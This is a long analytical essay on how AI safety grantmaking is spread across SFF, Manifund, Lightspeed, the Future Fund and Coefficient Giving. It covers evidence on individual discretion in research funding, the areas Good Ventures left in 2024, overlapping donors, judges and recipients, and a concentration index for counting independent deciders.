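A harder problem is that one program's veto doesn't bind the others. Suppose a harmful project has an admirer at each of three programs, and each program's check catches 80 percent of such projects. If the checks fail independently, the project will get past at least one of them 49 percent of the time. So enthusiasts should judge projects independently, but checkers should talk to each other. Public comments on proposals, which Manifund has, help checkers do this in a way that private refusals don't.

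Even perfect coordination among charitable funders wouldn't stop every project. One commenter on *Issues with centralised grantmaking* argued that people with risky ideas in a fashionable field such as AI can find a rich backer elsewhere. The commenter proposed telling these applicants plainly that their project might do harm, and offering them a call with a specialist who could talk them out of it or help make it safer. That would take an awkward conversation and a few hours of someone's time, which seems like little effort given how few projects need it.

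SFF's public disowning of grants does much less, since the money still goes out. It can warn other donors, and a recommender might hesitate to back something that colleagues will publicly reject. But a warning is far more useful before the grant is paid. SFF's recommenders get such warnings mainly from their discussions, which also make their judgments less independent, so this protection somewhat weakens the lone champion.

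### Program directors at an energy agency

Science agencies usually average the scores of several outside reviewers. The Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E), part of the US Department of Energy, collects such scores but lets a program director decide. Directors are technical experts on three-year terms, and the head of the agency nearly always accepts their choices. Researchers could therefore compare the directors' choices with those that the scores alone would have produced.

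In *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, Goldstein and Kearney (2024) compared program directors' selections with peer-review rankings for 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015. Each proposal had about three reviews, with scores from 1 to 5, and the directors selected 31 percent of the proposals. To imitate ordinary peer review, the economists ranked each program's proposals by average score and set a cutoff at the number its director had selected. Of the 165 projects that had finished by the end of 2015, 55 percent had ranked below the cutoff. If directors had ignored the scores, about 69 percent would have.

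The directors favored proposals that at least one reviewer scored highly. When Goldstein and Kearney analyzed each proposal's highest and lowest scores together, an extra point on the highest score was associated with a 16-percentage-point rise in the chance of selection, while the lowest score made no clear difference. Among proposals with the same average score, directors also tended to pick those that reviewers disagreed about. Proposals that reviewers called "creative" were selected more often than their scores predicted, though only 2 percent of reviews used the word.

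The low-scoring projects did about as well as the others. Across all projects, 45 percent produced a publication, 42 percent a patent application and 32 percent some commercial progress, such as private investment or a new company. None of these rates differed clearly between the two groups, but with only 165 projects the comparison is rough. For patent applications, the result is consistent with anything from about 20 percentage points fewer to 25 points more. Projects with an especially low lowest score were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application. This may be weak evidence for listening to detractors, or it may be chance, since only two of 15 comparisons showed a clear difference.

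The study also can't show what the rejected high scorers would have achieved, and a few years is too short to see whether the directors found any huge successes. Kearney invests with a firm that backs some ARPA-E companies.

This is decent evidence that an expert can overrule a panel's average without an obvious loss of quality, but it's weaker evidence for regranting. An ARPA-E director reads several outside reviews and the applicant's replies, builds a whole program and manages its projects, and the average award was about $2.4 million. A Manifund regrantor often spends a few hours on a $15,000 grant. Also, only one director decides on each ARPA-E proposal, so an applicant can't go from director to director until somebody agrees. The closest match in AI safety may be Coefficient Giving, where a grant typically needs approval from the investigator and one other person. The study therefore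 supports giving more freedom to grantmakers inside a large foundation at least as much as it supports spreading money outside it.

### Golden tickets

Some funders keep the panel but give each reviewer one chance to overrule it. CoARA's *Wildcard in the review panel*, an entry in a catalogue of ideas for reforming research assessment, describes a "golden ticket" that each reviewer can use once per funding call to fund a proposal directly. Feliciani, who wrote the entry, recommends golden tickets for proposals that a panel may treat unfairly, such as risky or interdisciplinary ones and those from disadvantaged applicants.

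Reviewers who use their tickets before the panel meets may waste them on proposals that would have won anyway. If they wait until afterwards, they know which proposals need a ticket, but they may be afraid to back a favorite once they hear that everyone else dislikes it. SFF has this second problem because its recommenders finalize their numbers only after the last discussion. It could ask them to commit a small part of their budgets before the first meeting and see whether those grants turn out differently.

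Giving each judge one ticket also limits the damage, since a panel of eight can make at most eight eccentric grants, whereas an SFF recommender with a few million dollars has no such limit.

Little is known about the results of golden tickets. At least two private foundations in Europe have tried them, according to Good Science Project's *High-Risk, High-Reward Research*. The US National Science Foundation is running a trial with the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, but rebuilding.tech's *Experimenting with NIH Funding* says the results may stay private. IFP already recommends that other agencies test the idea. RoRI's *The experimental research funder’s handbook* says detailed descriptions of such experiments are often missing, and Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, finds few randomized studies of peer review in general.

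### The same proposals, two sets of judges

A trial at the Volkswagen Foundation in Germany gives a better idea of how much the choice of judges matters. *Applicants as reviewers* (Butters, Benson Marshall and colleagues, 2026) reports that the foundation judged the same 140 proposals in the humanities and social sciences in two ways. In one, 323 applicants and co-applicants reviewed each other's work, with about ten reviews for each proposal. In the other, staff removed about half of the proposals and a panel of eight reviewed and discussed the rest. The applicants chose ten proposals and the panel chose eleven, but only three were on both lists. Lists drawn at random would share fewer than one on average, so the two groups agreed more than chance would predict but still disagreed on most of their choices.

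Adding a second group of judges can therefore change who gets money, even when both groups use the same criteria. This also suggests that SFF is right to tell rejected applicants to try again with a new panel. But Butters and colleagues couldn't say which list was better, because it was too early to see what the projects would produce.

They also found that differences between proposals explained only 8.9 percent of the variation in the applicants' scores, while differences between generous and harsh reviewers explained 20 percent. By these figures, a high score from a lone champion is very weak evidence about the proposal. If ten scores were averaged, differences between proposals would explain about half of the variation.

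Some of the remaining variation could be insight that only one reviewer had, and the figures can't separate that from noise. The reviewers didn't know whose proposals they were reading, while regrantors often choose people they know well. That should make a regrantor's judgment both more informative and more prone to favoritism.

Butters and colleagues also mention an earlier trial at the National Science Foundation, where bonus points for reviewers raised fears that they would drift towards the consensus. The Future Fund took a similar risk when it tied regrantors' pay to its own later decisions.

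### Passing part of a grant on

The most radical proposal, from Johan Bollen of Indiana University and his colleagues, would eliminate panels. Every scientist would get the same basic grant each year and have to pass on to other scientists a fixed share of whatever they received the year before. With a share of 50 percent, a scientist who got a basic grant of $50,000 and $150,000 from colleagues would give away $100,000 and keep the rest. The scientists whom others trust most would therefore also have the most to give.

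The researchers used 37 million papers from 20 years to simulate scientists giving each other money in proportion to how often they cited one another. Science (2013) reports that the result was "similar in shape to the actual distribution" of money from the two main US science agencies, at a fraction of the administrative cost. That's encouraging if the aim is to save time, but it's a bad sign for anyone hoping to fund different people, because thousands of independent givers could concentrate money about as much as a central agency does. However, citations are a poor guide to what scientists would do with real money, and two distributions can have the same shape with different people at the top.

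Friends could also trade grants. Scientific American's *Put your money where your citations are* raises concerns about "research cartels", and Bollen accepts that the system would need safeguards. According to BIEN, a network that promotes basic income, the Dutch parliament asked the national research funder to run a pilot, but that request is not evidence that the system works.

The problem would be worse in AI safety, where many of the best-informed people are each other's friends, colleagues and former students. Banning gifts between them would exclude most of the private knowledge that makes their judgment useful. The scheme also needs a list of everyone entitled to the basic grant. A government can use university staff lists, but in AI safety someone would have to decide whether a self-taught researcher in Lagos or a campaigner against AI development qualifies, and that person would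 have much the same power as a grantmaker.

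## Work the largest funder would not support

SFF and Manifund can do little to correct Coefficient Giving's mistakes unless they support work that it has refused or dropped. Coefficient doesn't publish a list of the applications it rejects. But Good Ventures, its main funder, announced in 2024 that it was leaving several areas, and its founder and his critics have publicly debated the decision.

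### What Good Ventures left

In June 2024 Good Ventures said it would stop funding "a handful of sub-causes" that made up less than 5 percent of its yearly grantmaking. No focus area would lose more than a tenth of its money, and by default Good Ventures would stop adding new causes. It said its leaders were stretched too thin across too many strategies and wanted to concentrate on those they felt "more bought in" to. It stressed that the decision was its own, not that of Open Philanthropy's staff. It also admitted that it was probably leaving significant opportunities unfunded, and hoped other donors would fund some of them.

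Habryka later estimated that Good Ventures was giving about $600 million a year on Open Philanthropy's advice. If so, the exits came to at most $30 million a year across all causes. SFF gave $24.0 million in 2024, so it couldn't have covered that full amount even if it had dropped all its other grantees.

Good Ventures didn't say which areas it was leaving. In *An update from Good Ventures* (2024), a forum post about the decision, Berger said it wouldn't start funding research on whether digital minds could be moral patients (beings whose interests count morally), which Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore. A commenter listed other affected areas they knew of, including the welfare of wild animals, insects and farmed shrimp. Berger confirmed that some of the exits concerned AI.

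Berger called such heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk, and asked donors interested in digital minds to get in touch. He also said that Open Philanthropy would work on the dropped areas if a new donor wanted to pay for them. Berger (2025) reports in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that donors other than Good Ventures accounted for about 15 percent of the money Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024. But its biggest success with those donors was a $104 million fund against lead poisoning, so we can infer little from that figure about whether it found donors for the AI work.

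In October 2025 Berger announced a partial reversal. Good Ventures was now open to funding work on digital minds and would consider a wider range of right-of-center AI policy groups and a few smaller areas case by case.

### Why it left

Habryka thinks the main cause was Moskovitz's concern for his reputation. *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* (TimothyTelleenLawton, 2025) summarizes Habryka's view that this concern grew around mid-2023 or early 2024 and tightly restricted what Open Philanthropy could do.

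Moskovitz replied to many of the comments on Berger's post and objected that this explanation was too narrow. Each new area also added stress and used up his energy, attention and political influence, which he called "more finite than capital". For example, he had thought about insect welfare for a long time and still wasn't convinced that it deserved money more than chickens, cows or pigs, so he wanted someone who believed in it to take over. He was also anxious about retaliation for his national political work, and he didn't want to find out that he'd paid to give a platform to someone he loathed.

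One commenter pointed out that most of the bad press had been about areas Good Ventures was keeping. This counts against the simplest version of Habryka's explanation, though a donor might also drop an area to avoid a controversy that hasn't happened yet.

Someone suggested that Good Ventures could give a large sum to an independent regrantor and let it fund the strange projects. Moskovitz replied that he had once proposed this himself, but his team had told him, correctly in his view, that critics would hold him responsible for the grants anyway. Many people in San Francisco resented him for supporting Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney he hadn't voted for, because Good Ventures had made a 2019 grant to a group that backed Boudin years later.

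Regrantors can use judgment a large donor lacks, but a donor who feels answerable for every grant won't want to pay for choices he dislikes. This limits how well regranting can act as a check on him. In 2026 Moskovitz nevertheless became a donor to SFF's main round, which gives other people much more say than his 2024 comments suggested he would accept, though its donors see the proposed grants before they commit.

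### Lightcone Infrastructure

Lightcone began losing this support before the 2024 announcement. Good Ventures had awarded it $4.5 million over two years in September 2022. Habryka applied again in the spring of 2023 and says he waited six months to hear that Open Philanthropy would fund only LessWrong. The next award was smaller. After the announcement, Habryka understood that Open Philanthropy could no longer fund Lightcone at all.

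| Date | Source | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Good Ventures | $4.5M over two years |
| October 2023 | Good Ventures | $2.96M over two years |
| 2023 | SFF | $410,000 |
| 2025 | SFF | $1.31M, of which $500,000 was a matching pledge |
| June 2025 to January 2026 | Four Manifund regrantors | $135,000 |

By late 2024 Lightcone had about $200,000 in the bank and expected to spend $3 million over the next year. Habryka wrote in *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* (2024) that Lightcone's past funders still thought it was cost-effective but mostly could no longer support it, and he asked readers for the money.

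Donations in the year after the appeal roughly covered Lightcone's 2025 net spending of $3.1 million, which was more than Good Ventures had been paying per year. That spending included about $2 million for two years of mortgage interest on Lighthaven, Lightcone's conference venue in Berkeley. SFF's 2025 recommendation equaled about 40 percent of the $3.1 million, and the Manifund grants about 4 percent. Two of the four regrantors, Larsen and Mangla, work at the AI Futures Project, whose best-known website Lightcone had built. They had good reason to know the quality of Lightcone's work, but they were judging an organization that had worked with their employer.

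Other donors replaced the money but did not offer the security of a two-year grant. Lightcone needed about $2 million for 2026, and Habryka expected to shut it down if it raised less than $1.4 million. Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* shows a total of $1,457,155.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

MIRI is a less clear case of withdrawal. In 2020 Open Philanthropy awarded it about $7.7 million over two years, part of which came from another donor. That grant would have run out around 2022, and neither Good Ventures nor Berger named MIRI in 2024. Habryka did mention it as one of the unusual groups Open Philanthropy had been right to support.

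The Survival and Flourishing Fund's $54,000 for 2024 replaced little of the nearly $4 million a year that MIRI had received under the 2020 award. The fund recommended far more in 2025, but mostly as a matching pledge, so MIRI could count on only $215,000 unless it found other donors.

MIRI had other supporters, so the two funders' grants were not its whole income. Still, a panel whose support varies so widely from year to year is a poor substitute for a funder that commits several million dollars in advance. But the panel did give MIRI somewhere to reapply, which it would not have had if Good Ventures had been the only large donor.

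### Campaigns for a pause

There's even less evidence that Good Ventures dropped campaigns to pause or halt AI development. Nobody listed these campaigns among the exits, and it may never have supported them much. In late 2024 Open Philanthropy's AI governance staff wrote that they were still very uncertain about the risks and how to address them. Most of their funding had therefore gone to training people and basic research, with less going to campaigns for specific measures.

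The smaller programs have given little to pause campaigns. Lightspeed gave three of them $138,900 in 2023. SFF's 2025 table lists no grant to PauseAI, but SFF has funded MIRI, whose leaders argue for an international halt, and that money may be the largest contribution any of these programs has made to the cause. Manifund says its regrantors gave $10,000 to a campaign to persuade people that a US-China AI treaty is needed. They also gave $5,000 to Evitable, a new nonprofit that talks to the public about AI risk. Together these two grants were less than 1 percent of the round, and neither recipient is necessarily a pause campaign.

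SFF's organizers also blocked the advocacy grants that its speculators wanted to make in 2026. In *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, Habryka called SFF "risk averse and opinionated" about the grants it allows. Advocacy covers much more than calls for a pause, so it's hard to say how much of the blocked money would have gone to pause campaigns. But independent judges like the speculators are supposed to fund projects that a cautious foundation avoids, and SFF prevented them from doing so.

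On this evidence, an activist whom Coefficient turned down would have struggled to get more than a small grant from any of the four programs. Pause campaigns may have found money elsewhere.

### The moral status of AI systems

Work on digital minds lost one funder and gained several others within about a year. Open Philanthropy had made at least one grant in this area before it considered a larger program. Longterm Wiki's *Université de Montréal* reproduces a record of that grant, which was $210,552 for research on AI consciousness and moral patienthood. Manifund also gave $7,200 for Rob Long in 2023, before the withdrawal.

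In *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, a forum discussion, someone from the research organization Rethink Priorities guessed that the change had cost the group significant funding for work on digital sentience, the capacity of AI systems to have experiences. The group had raised some money elsewhere, but no donor had made a long-term commitment. The writer called the estimate speculative, which makes sense because Good Ventures had mostly declined to enter the field rather than left it, so nobody can know how much it would have given.

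In May 2025, *Digital sentience funding opportunities* announced a consortium to fund work on digital sentience, led by Longview Philanthropy with The Navigation Fund and Macroscopic Ventures. It offered research fellowships, money for people changing careers, and grants for applied projects. *New round of digital minds funding opportunities at Longview* (2026) announced a second call for proposals, which closed in July. Typical grants in that round were $50,000 to $2 million, according to Media Rights Agenda's *Longview Philanthropy Opens Applications for Digital Minds Research, AI Ethics Grants*.

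The programs that had spread out their decisions gave much less. In 2025 SFF's Freedom recommenders directed $166,000 to the Rethink Priorities team that studies how to compare moral views, and $83,000 to Compassion in Machine Learning, which tries to make AI systems care about nonhumans. Two Manifund regrantors gave Compassion in Machine Learning another $30,000. Both groups work on topics close to AI's moral status, but neither grant was specifically for it.

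Berger's update in October 2025 then brought Good Ventures back, about 16 months after it had left. The area probably has more money now than it would have had in 2024, since three other funders were already there when Good Ventures returned. Good Ventures had hoped for this when it withdrew. But those funders were foundations and professional advisers. No panel or group of regrantors had to discover the topic, because Berger had publicly told donors that it needed money.

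### Did Good Ventures cut off a whole community?

Habryka called the 2024 decision a "blacklist". He saw it more as a ban on certain methods, associations and conclusions than as a cut in the number of Good Ventures' priorities, and thought it applied even to people working on the funder's own top priority. He was thinking mainly of the rationality community, which grew up around LessWrong and has produced many AI safety researchers. Its members try to practice "decoupling", or judging an idea separately from the other views of the person who holds it.

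Moskovitz conceded much of this. He had come to see decoupling as an invitation to people with fringe opinions, and didn't want to pay for the places that welcomed them. He had first tried to remove individual grants, but he couldn't predict well enough which ones he would regret and didn't sufficiently trust Open Philanthropy's judgment either, so he made broad cuts. "I don't want to be responsible for that community anymore," he wrote, even if supporting it did more good than harm.

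That nearly confirms Habryka's charge, but "whole community" is too strong. Habryka lists Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt among the people whose work he admires. Both are best known for their research at Redwood, and Coefficient's staff have since recommended more than $70 million for Redwood. The cuts seem to have affected the community's institutions, such as its forum and venue, much more than researchers with ties to it.

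One reply to Habryka is that people overestimate how much Open Philanthropy was funding. A commenter noted that it had only two grantmakers for technical AI safety, and guessed that the small field had few exciting projects. Habryka answered that it was still by far the largest funder, with around $50 million a year for technical work alone. Coefficient's technical giving then more than tripled in 2025, which fits badly with the commenter's guess. A shortage of projects also can't explain why Lightcone lost its grants, because Open Philanthropy had already judged it worth millions.

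The reply is more convincing for conservative AI policy. Open Philanthropy's staff said they had looked for good right-of-center projects for years, and that millions of dollars were available if they could find more. Habryka thought they didn't know the right people. Another possible reason for the shortage is that people who hear that the largest funder avoids right-of-center groups are less likely to start one.

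The staff also said that Good Ventures is among the most open and flexible of the AI funders they advise. If most of the other donors are pickier, few will fund the projects it refuses. The staff acknowledged that these donors decline most of their recommendations, though the donors had given tens of millions of dollars on their advice in a year, some of it to groups that Good Ventures had stopped funding. By one outside estimate, groups in the categories that Good Ventures avoids could reach only about a quarter of the field's philanthropic money, and SFF held them to a bar 1.5 to 3 times as high.

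Habryka's most serious complaint was that Open Philanthropy's staff, and people close to them, had repeatedly discouraged him from working on SFF and Lightspeed, two alternative funding programs. Another commenter thought it was natural to leave those programs to Tallinn, since a program that depended on Open Philanthropy would hardly be independent of it. Habryka replied that he had asked only for help with development and running costs. Moskovitz wrote that he was sorry if Habryka had been discouraged, and accepted "a good deal of responsibility" for the time the field had lost.

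Habryka and Moskovitz also disagreed about what attracts new donors. Habryka believes that strange but serious work, such as MIRI's, drew in Tallinn, McCaleb and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Moskovitz had watched the movement become less appealing to other funders as it took on more fringe causes. Both could be right about different donors. Coefficient Giving more than doubled the money it directed from other donors in 2025, but growing AI fortunes and a larger fundraising team could explain the increase just as well as the cuts could.

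### Rejected work and early work

A small funder can help by paying for work that Coefficient will never support or isn't yet ready to support. Only the first kind goes against Coefficient's judgment, and it is harder to document.

Early support leaves a clear trail of grants, as it did for Timaeus, and programs have every reason to publicize such cases.

A project should count as rejected only if there is evidence that a funder turned it down. Open Philanthropy's staff say that most outside guesses about why they declined something are wrong, and that they often pass on good projects because they lack time or aren't the right funder. Many projects never reach them. Nanda's $60,000 grant to a fellowship for people who blog about AI was useful, but it didn't overrule another funder. He wrote that the fellowship had "fallen through the cracks" and that he saw no sign that others had evaluated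 and rejected it.

Lightcone is the best-documented case because both sides described the refusal in public and Lightcone published its accounts. SaferAI, which couldn't take Open Philanthropy's money, is a smaller case. SFF recommended $311,000 for it in 2025, in addition to Gleave's regrant. That year SFF also recommended $777,000 for the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, but we can't conclude from its politics alone that Good Ventures turned it down.

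Good Ventures had refused to fund work on digital minds, but by the end of 2025 it was willing to. A grant made for such work early that year then looked like early support for something Good Ventures would fund. Anyone counting only the projects that Coefficient never accepts would have dropped the grant from the list just as the other funders seemed to have been proved right.

Grants that Coefficient arranges with other donors are also hard to count. Berger said in 2025 that Open Philanthropy's public database generally left them out, partly to avoid taking credit for other people's giving. If its staff found a new donor for a group that Good Ventures had dropped, the database would show only that the grants had stopped.

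## How far the programs share money, judges and recipients

Since 2019, four programs with very different rules have given applicants somewhere to apply besides the large foundations, though two have closed.

| | SFF | FTX Future Fund regrants | Lightspeed Grants | Manifund regrants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main source of money | Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 | Bankman-Fried | Tallinn | An anonymous donor and SFF in 2023, unnamed donors since |
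| Judges | 12 recommenders and about 40 speculators in 2026 | Over 100 regrantors | About 5 evaluators | 22 regrantors since 2023 |
| Who chose them | Tallinn and SFF's organizers | The fund's staff | Lightcone and its donors | Manifund's staff, some donors |
| Approval | One recommender is enough, but donors set the budgets | One regrantor, after a staff check for harm | One evaluator is enough, and joint backers split the cost | One regrantor, with a rarely used staff veto |
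| Total | $136M in 2019–2025, $63M recommended in 2026 | $31M by June 2022 | $9.6M | $5.1M by mid-2026 |
| Typical recipient | An organization with a charity to receive the money | A student or career changer, though most money went to organizations | An independent researcher or small team | A small project or one person |
| What outsiders can see | Amounts by organization and track, and most judges' names | Grants, but not who chose them | Amounts and short project names | Proposals, amounts, names and reasons |

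SFF's recommenders have somewhat less power than the table suggests. Manifund reports that in September 2026 the head of Survival and Flourishing Corp, which runs SFF's rounds, admitted that the company had not processed some applications the recommenders wanted to fund. In October SFF withdrew a published recommendation for John Wentworth because of public statements it found objectionable. It had already paid him a speculation grant.

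### The same donors

Tallinn's money has reached three of the four programs, and only the Future Fund had no visible connection to him. He is SFF's main donor and was Lightspeed's largest. SFF also supplied about $0.4 million of the $1.9 million that Manifund had for regranting in 2023. The $0.4 million probably came out of a larger award. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) lists $1.24 million for Manifold Markets, payable to the nonprofit that runs Manifund. A later SFF panel recommended another $90,000 for Manifund itself.

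SFF has had donors other than Tallinn, but some of them are close to him. In the second half of 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit he co-founded that campaigns on the risks of AI, funded $1.55 million of the $9.16 million that the panel recommended. Moskovitz's arrival in 2026 matters more for SFF's survival. If Tallinn had left before that year's main round, SFF would have lost 54 percent of its money, compared with all of it in 2025.

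But Moskovitz and Tallinn now both also give to Lightcone Commons. Its first round has grown to about $45 million, roughly twice what Habryka expected. He first listed their gifts as $10 million and $5 million. If those amounts haven't changed, they make up about a third of the round, but Lightcone Commons no longer publishes either one.

Grantmakers also fund each other. In the second half of 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and Lightspeed together recommended $762,000 for the Long-Term Future Fund. In 2024, SFF listed $530,000 for the AI Risk Mitigation Fund and $522,000 for Longview. The Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund then became donors to Lightcone Commons. Most of their money probably came from other sources, so they do add some variety. But a list of six donors can look more varied than it is when one of them has helped fund two of the others.

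Open Philanthropy also supported Lightcone during the year it ran Lightspeed, though it didn't pay for the grants.

### The same judges

Habryka has worked on more of these programs than anyone else whose role is public. He helped run the Long-Term Future Fund, sat on SFF's 2021 panel, and both ran Lightspeed and evaluated its applications. He now runs Lightcone Commons and evaluates applications there too. Manifund's *Who we'd like as regrantors* (2026) also lists him.

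His case is unusual only in degree, because many people who judge for one program work for an organization that another program funds.

| Person | Has judged for | Own organization or work | Which programs funded it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oliver Habryka | Long-Term Future Fund, SFF, Lightspeed, Lightcone Commons | Lightcone Infrastructure | SFF, Manifund |
| Thomas Larsen | Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund | AI Futures Project | SFF, Manifund |
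| Zvi Mowshowitz | SFF, Lightcone Commons | Balsa Policy Institute | SFF |
| Nate Soares | SFF, Lightcone Commons | MIRI | SFF |
| Ryan Kidd | Manifund | MATS | SFF, Lightspeed, Manifund |
| Marius Hobbhahn | Manifund | Apollo Research | SFF, Lightspeed, Manifund |
| Adam Gleave | Manifund | FAR.AI | SFF, Lightspeed |
| Elizabeth Van Nostrand | Lightcone Commons | Her own research | Lightspeed |

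The Long-Term Future Fund has been a common starting point for people in these programs. Habryka, Larsen, Caleb Parikh and Linchuan Zhang were all helping to run it when it made the grants described in *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Parikh is now an evaluator for Lightcone Commons. Zhang is on Manifund's wish list, as are Leopold Aschenbrenner and Avital Balwit, who both worked for the FTX Future Fund.

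Lightcone Commons has the clearest overlap with other programs. At least five of its fifteen confirmed evaluators had already judged for SFF, Lightspeed or Manifund: Habryka, Mowshowitz, Soares, Richard Ngo and the blogger Scott Alexander. Manifund tried to avoid such overlap for 2026 by favoring people without other good ways to make grants, and only Habryka and Ngo are on both its list and the Lightcone Commons list.

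Manifund overlaps with SFF because some of its grantmakers work for groups that SFF has funded. Of the 14 people who made grants in Manifund's 2025 round, at least six worked during the round for a group that SFF funded in 2024 or 2025. Those six directed about 47 percent of the money. At least ten of the 34 people Manifund would like as grantmakers for 2026 also work for such a group.

People also move between recommending grants and receiving them. Daniel Kokotajlo was an SFF recommender in early 2023 and later founded the AI Futures Project, which got SFF's largest grant in 2025. Hobbhahn ran a group that Manifund's regrantors supported, and later had a regranting budget of his own. Manifund considers this movement a strength and compares it to technology startups, where founders often sell their companies and then invest in new ones. Someone who has built a research group is probably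 better than most at spotting others who can.

The drawback is that judges and applicants come to depend on each other. In May 2025 Kidd, Chen and Neel Nanda each gave $5,000 to the AI Futures Project, where their fellow regrantor Larsen works. The sums are small, the project was well regarded and Manifund published all three grants, so there's no reason to suspect a favor. The programs' conflict rules stop people from funding themselves. Under those rules, the $33,000 that Mowshowitz's own institute got from SFF's Freedom Track in 2024 should have come from the track's other two members. But none of the programs' rules deal very well with the possibility that a judge will favor an applicant who may be judging next year.

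In 2026, SFF formed a panel of nine trusted organizations to comment on 30 to 35 proposed grants whose value was in dispute. It has named four of them, all of which have received SFF money: the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. According to Manifund, the panel's opinions aren't binding, and SFF says an earlier description of the panel as able to veto grants was wrong. Even so, an applicant with a disputed project may now need the goodwill of organizations that compete with it for the same money.

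The judges on SFF's Fairness Track look more separate. None of its named recommenders (Irene Solaiman, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Bálint Gyevnár) appears among Manifund's regrantors or Lightcone Commons' evaluators. The Future Fund had more regrantors than all the other programs combined, but without their names, outsiders can't tell whether they were the most varied group of judges or mostly the same people who judged for the other programs.

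### The same recipients

The counts below match recipients by name in the published lists. In the second half of 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and Lightspeed ran side by side, and SFF listed both sets of grants in one table with 118 rows. Eleven recipients had a recommendation from both panels, 84 from Lightspeed's alone and 23 from SFF's alone. Two of the 84, Orthogonal and Wytham Abbey, also had speculation grants from SFF.

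The count compares the 88 projects in Manifund's 2025 round with SFF's lists for 2024 and 2025. It treats AI Digest as part of Sage Future, which produces it. For the Future Fund, the count covers only the 16 regrants that Beckstead and colleagues named, and compares them with SFF's lists from 2023 to 2025.

| List | Compared with | Recipients on both | Share of the list's recipients | Share of the list's money |
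|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFF, second half of 2023 | Lightspeed | 11 | 32% | 56% |
| Lightspeed, 2023 | SFF, same round | 11 | 12% | 23% |
| Manifund, 2025 round | SFF, 2024 and 2025 | 10 | 11% | 41% |
| Future Fund, 16 named regrants | SFF, 2023 to 2025 | 4 | 25% | 58% |

In every row, the shared recipients are a minority but receive a much larger share of the money. At Manifund, the ten shared projects averaged about $82,000 each, and the other 78 averaged about $15,000. The programs mostly fund the same established organizations but differ in which individuals and very small projects they fund.

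Programs may fund the same recipients for reasons other than agreement among their judges. A group with ten employees needs more than one funder and has someone whose job is to apply to all of them, while a student who wants $5,000 stops applying after the first grant. SFF also couldn't pay individuals directly, which excluded many of Lightspeed's recipients whatever SFF's panel thought of them. To tell how much of the overlap reflects agreement, one would need to know which applicants each program rejected, and none of the four has published that.

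SFF's second panel in 2023 shared 32 percent of its recipients with Lightspeed, a rival program running at the same time, and 18 percent, or six recipients, with SFF's first panel six months earlier. The overlap between SFF's own panels was probably smaller because groups that had just been funded didn't apply again so soon. In the Volkswagen Foundation's trial, the two sets of judges agreed on three of the panel's eleven choices. These comparisons help only a little, but by the Volkswagen standard, SFF and Lightspeed agreed about as much as any two panels might.

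The two programs' lists of recipients also overlap more over time. At least six Lightspeed recipients that SFF's panel did not fund in 2023 received SFF grants in 2024 or 2025, including Global Shield, which works on catastrophic risks ($424,000), and the researcher James Payor ($202,000). Lightspeed may have found them first, or they may have become easier to judge as they grew.

Manifund has usually funded the shared groups after SFF. SFF had already supported at least six of the ten before Manifund's 2025 round began: Lightcone, PIBBSS, Apart Research, Tarbell, the AI Futures Project and Decode Research. Regrantors who funded those six were backing known successes, which is reasonable but doesn't find new groups. Manifund's early years look better in this respect, since its regrantors funded Neuronpedia, now one of Decode's projects, in 2023, a year before SFF's grant to Decode.

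At least three organizations (Apollo, Timaeus and MATS) have received money from all of SFF, Lightspeed and Manifund. In the second half of 2023, Apollo got about $605,000 from SFF, $277,000 from Lightspeed and $335,000 from Manifund's regrantors. Lightspeed also recommended $52,000 for a "trajectory models study" under the name Bloom, probably the Joseph Bloom who had received $25,000 through Manifund a month earlier. If so, three of the six early successes in Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) also had Lightspeed's support in 2023.

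The counts probably miss some overlap, because Lightspeed's table often gives only a surname and a topic. For example, it lists $187,500 for an alignment summit under Gleave, the surname of FAR.AI's chief executive, but the count treats the summit and FAR.AI as separate recipients. SFF also reduced its grants to groups that Lightspeed had already funded, so the shared groups' portion of SFF's money would otherwise have been higher than 56 percent. The Future Fund's 16 examples may overstate the overlap, because its staff chose grants they found interesting, and famous names were more likely to be included. The 58 percent figure depends mostly on one $5 million grant to Ought. The count also leaves out SFF's rounds before 2023 and most of Manifund's grants before 2025.

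### Counting equal deciders

Economists measure the concentration of a market with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of all the shares:

*H* = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

The index is 1 when one company has the whole market and close to zero when thousands of small ones divide it. Dividing 1 by *H* gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same concentration.

Suppose a field has four funders with 60, 20, 10 and 10 percent of the money. The index is 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.42, so the field is about as concentrated as one with 2.4 equal funders. If the largest funder splits half its money equally among ten regrantors, it still decides how to spend 30 percent of the total, and each regrantor decides how to spend 3 percent.

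| | Sources of money | Deciders |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | 60, 20, 10, 10 | 30, 20, 10, 10, and ten of 3 |
| Index | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| Equivalent number of equals | 2.4 | 6.3 |

The number of equal deciders rises from 2.4 to 6.3, but the index for sources of money stays at 0.42. In both cases, the field would lose 60 percent of its money if the largest donor went bankrupt. The Future Fund's grantees lost funding this way in 2022.

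The 6.3 is also the best case, because the index counts each regrantor as deciding independently. The true figure is still 2.4 if all ten would make the same choices as the foundation's staff, and about 5.1 if they form two groups of five and the members of each group fund the same things.

The same calculation can be applied to real programs. The fourteen people in Manifund's 2025 round gave amounts ranging from $100 to about $450,000, so together they were equivalent to about eight equal regrantors. The track totals in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 announcement imply that its twelve recommenders were equivalent to at most about ten equal ones, because the three on the Freedom Track had much more to give than the three on the Fairness Track. All of the money came from one donor, so the index by source was 1.

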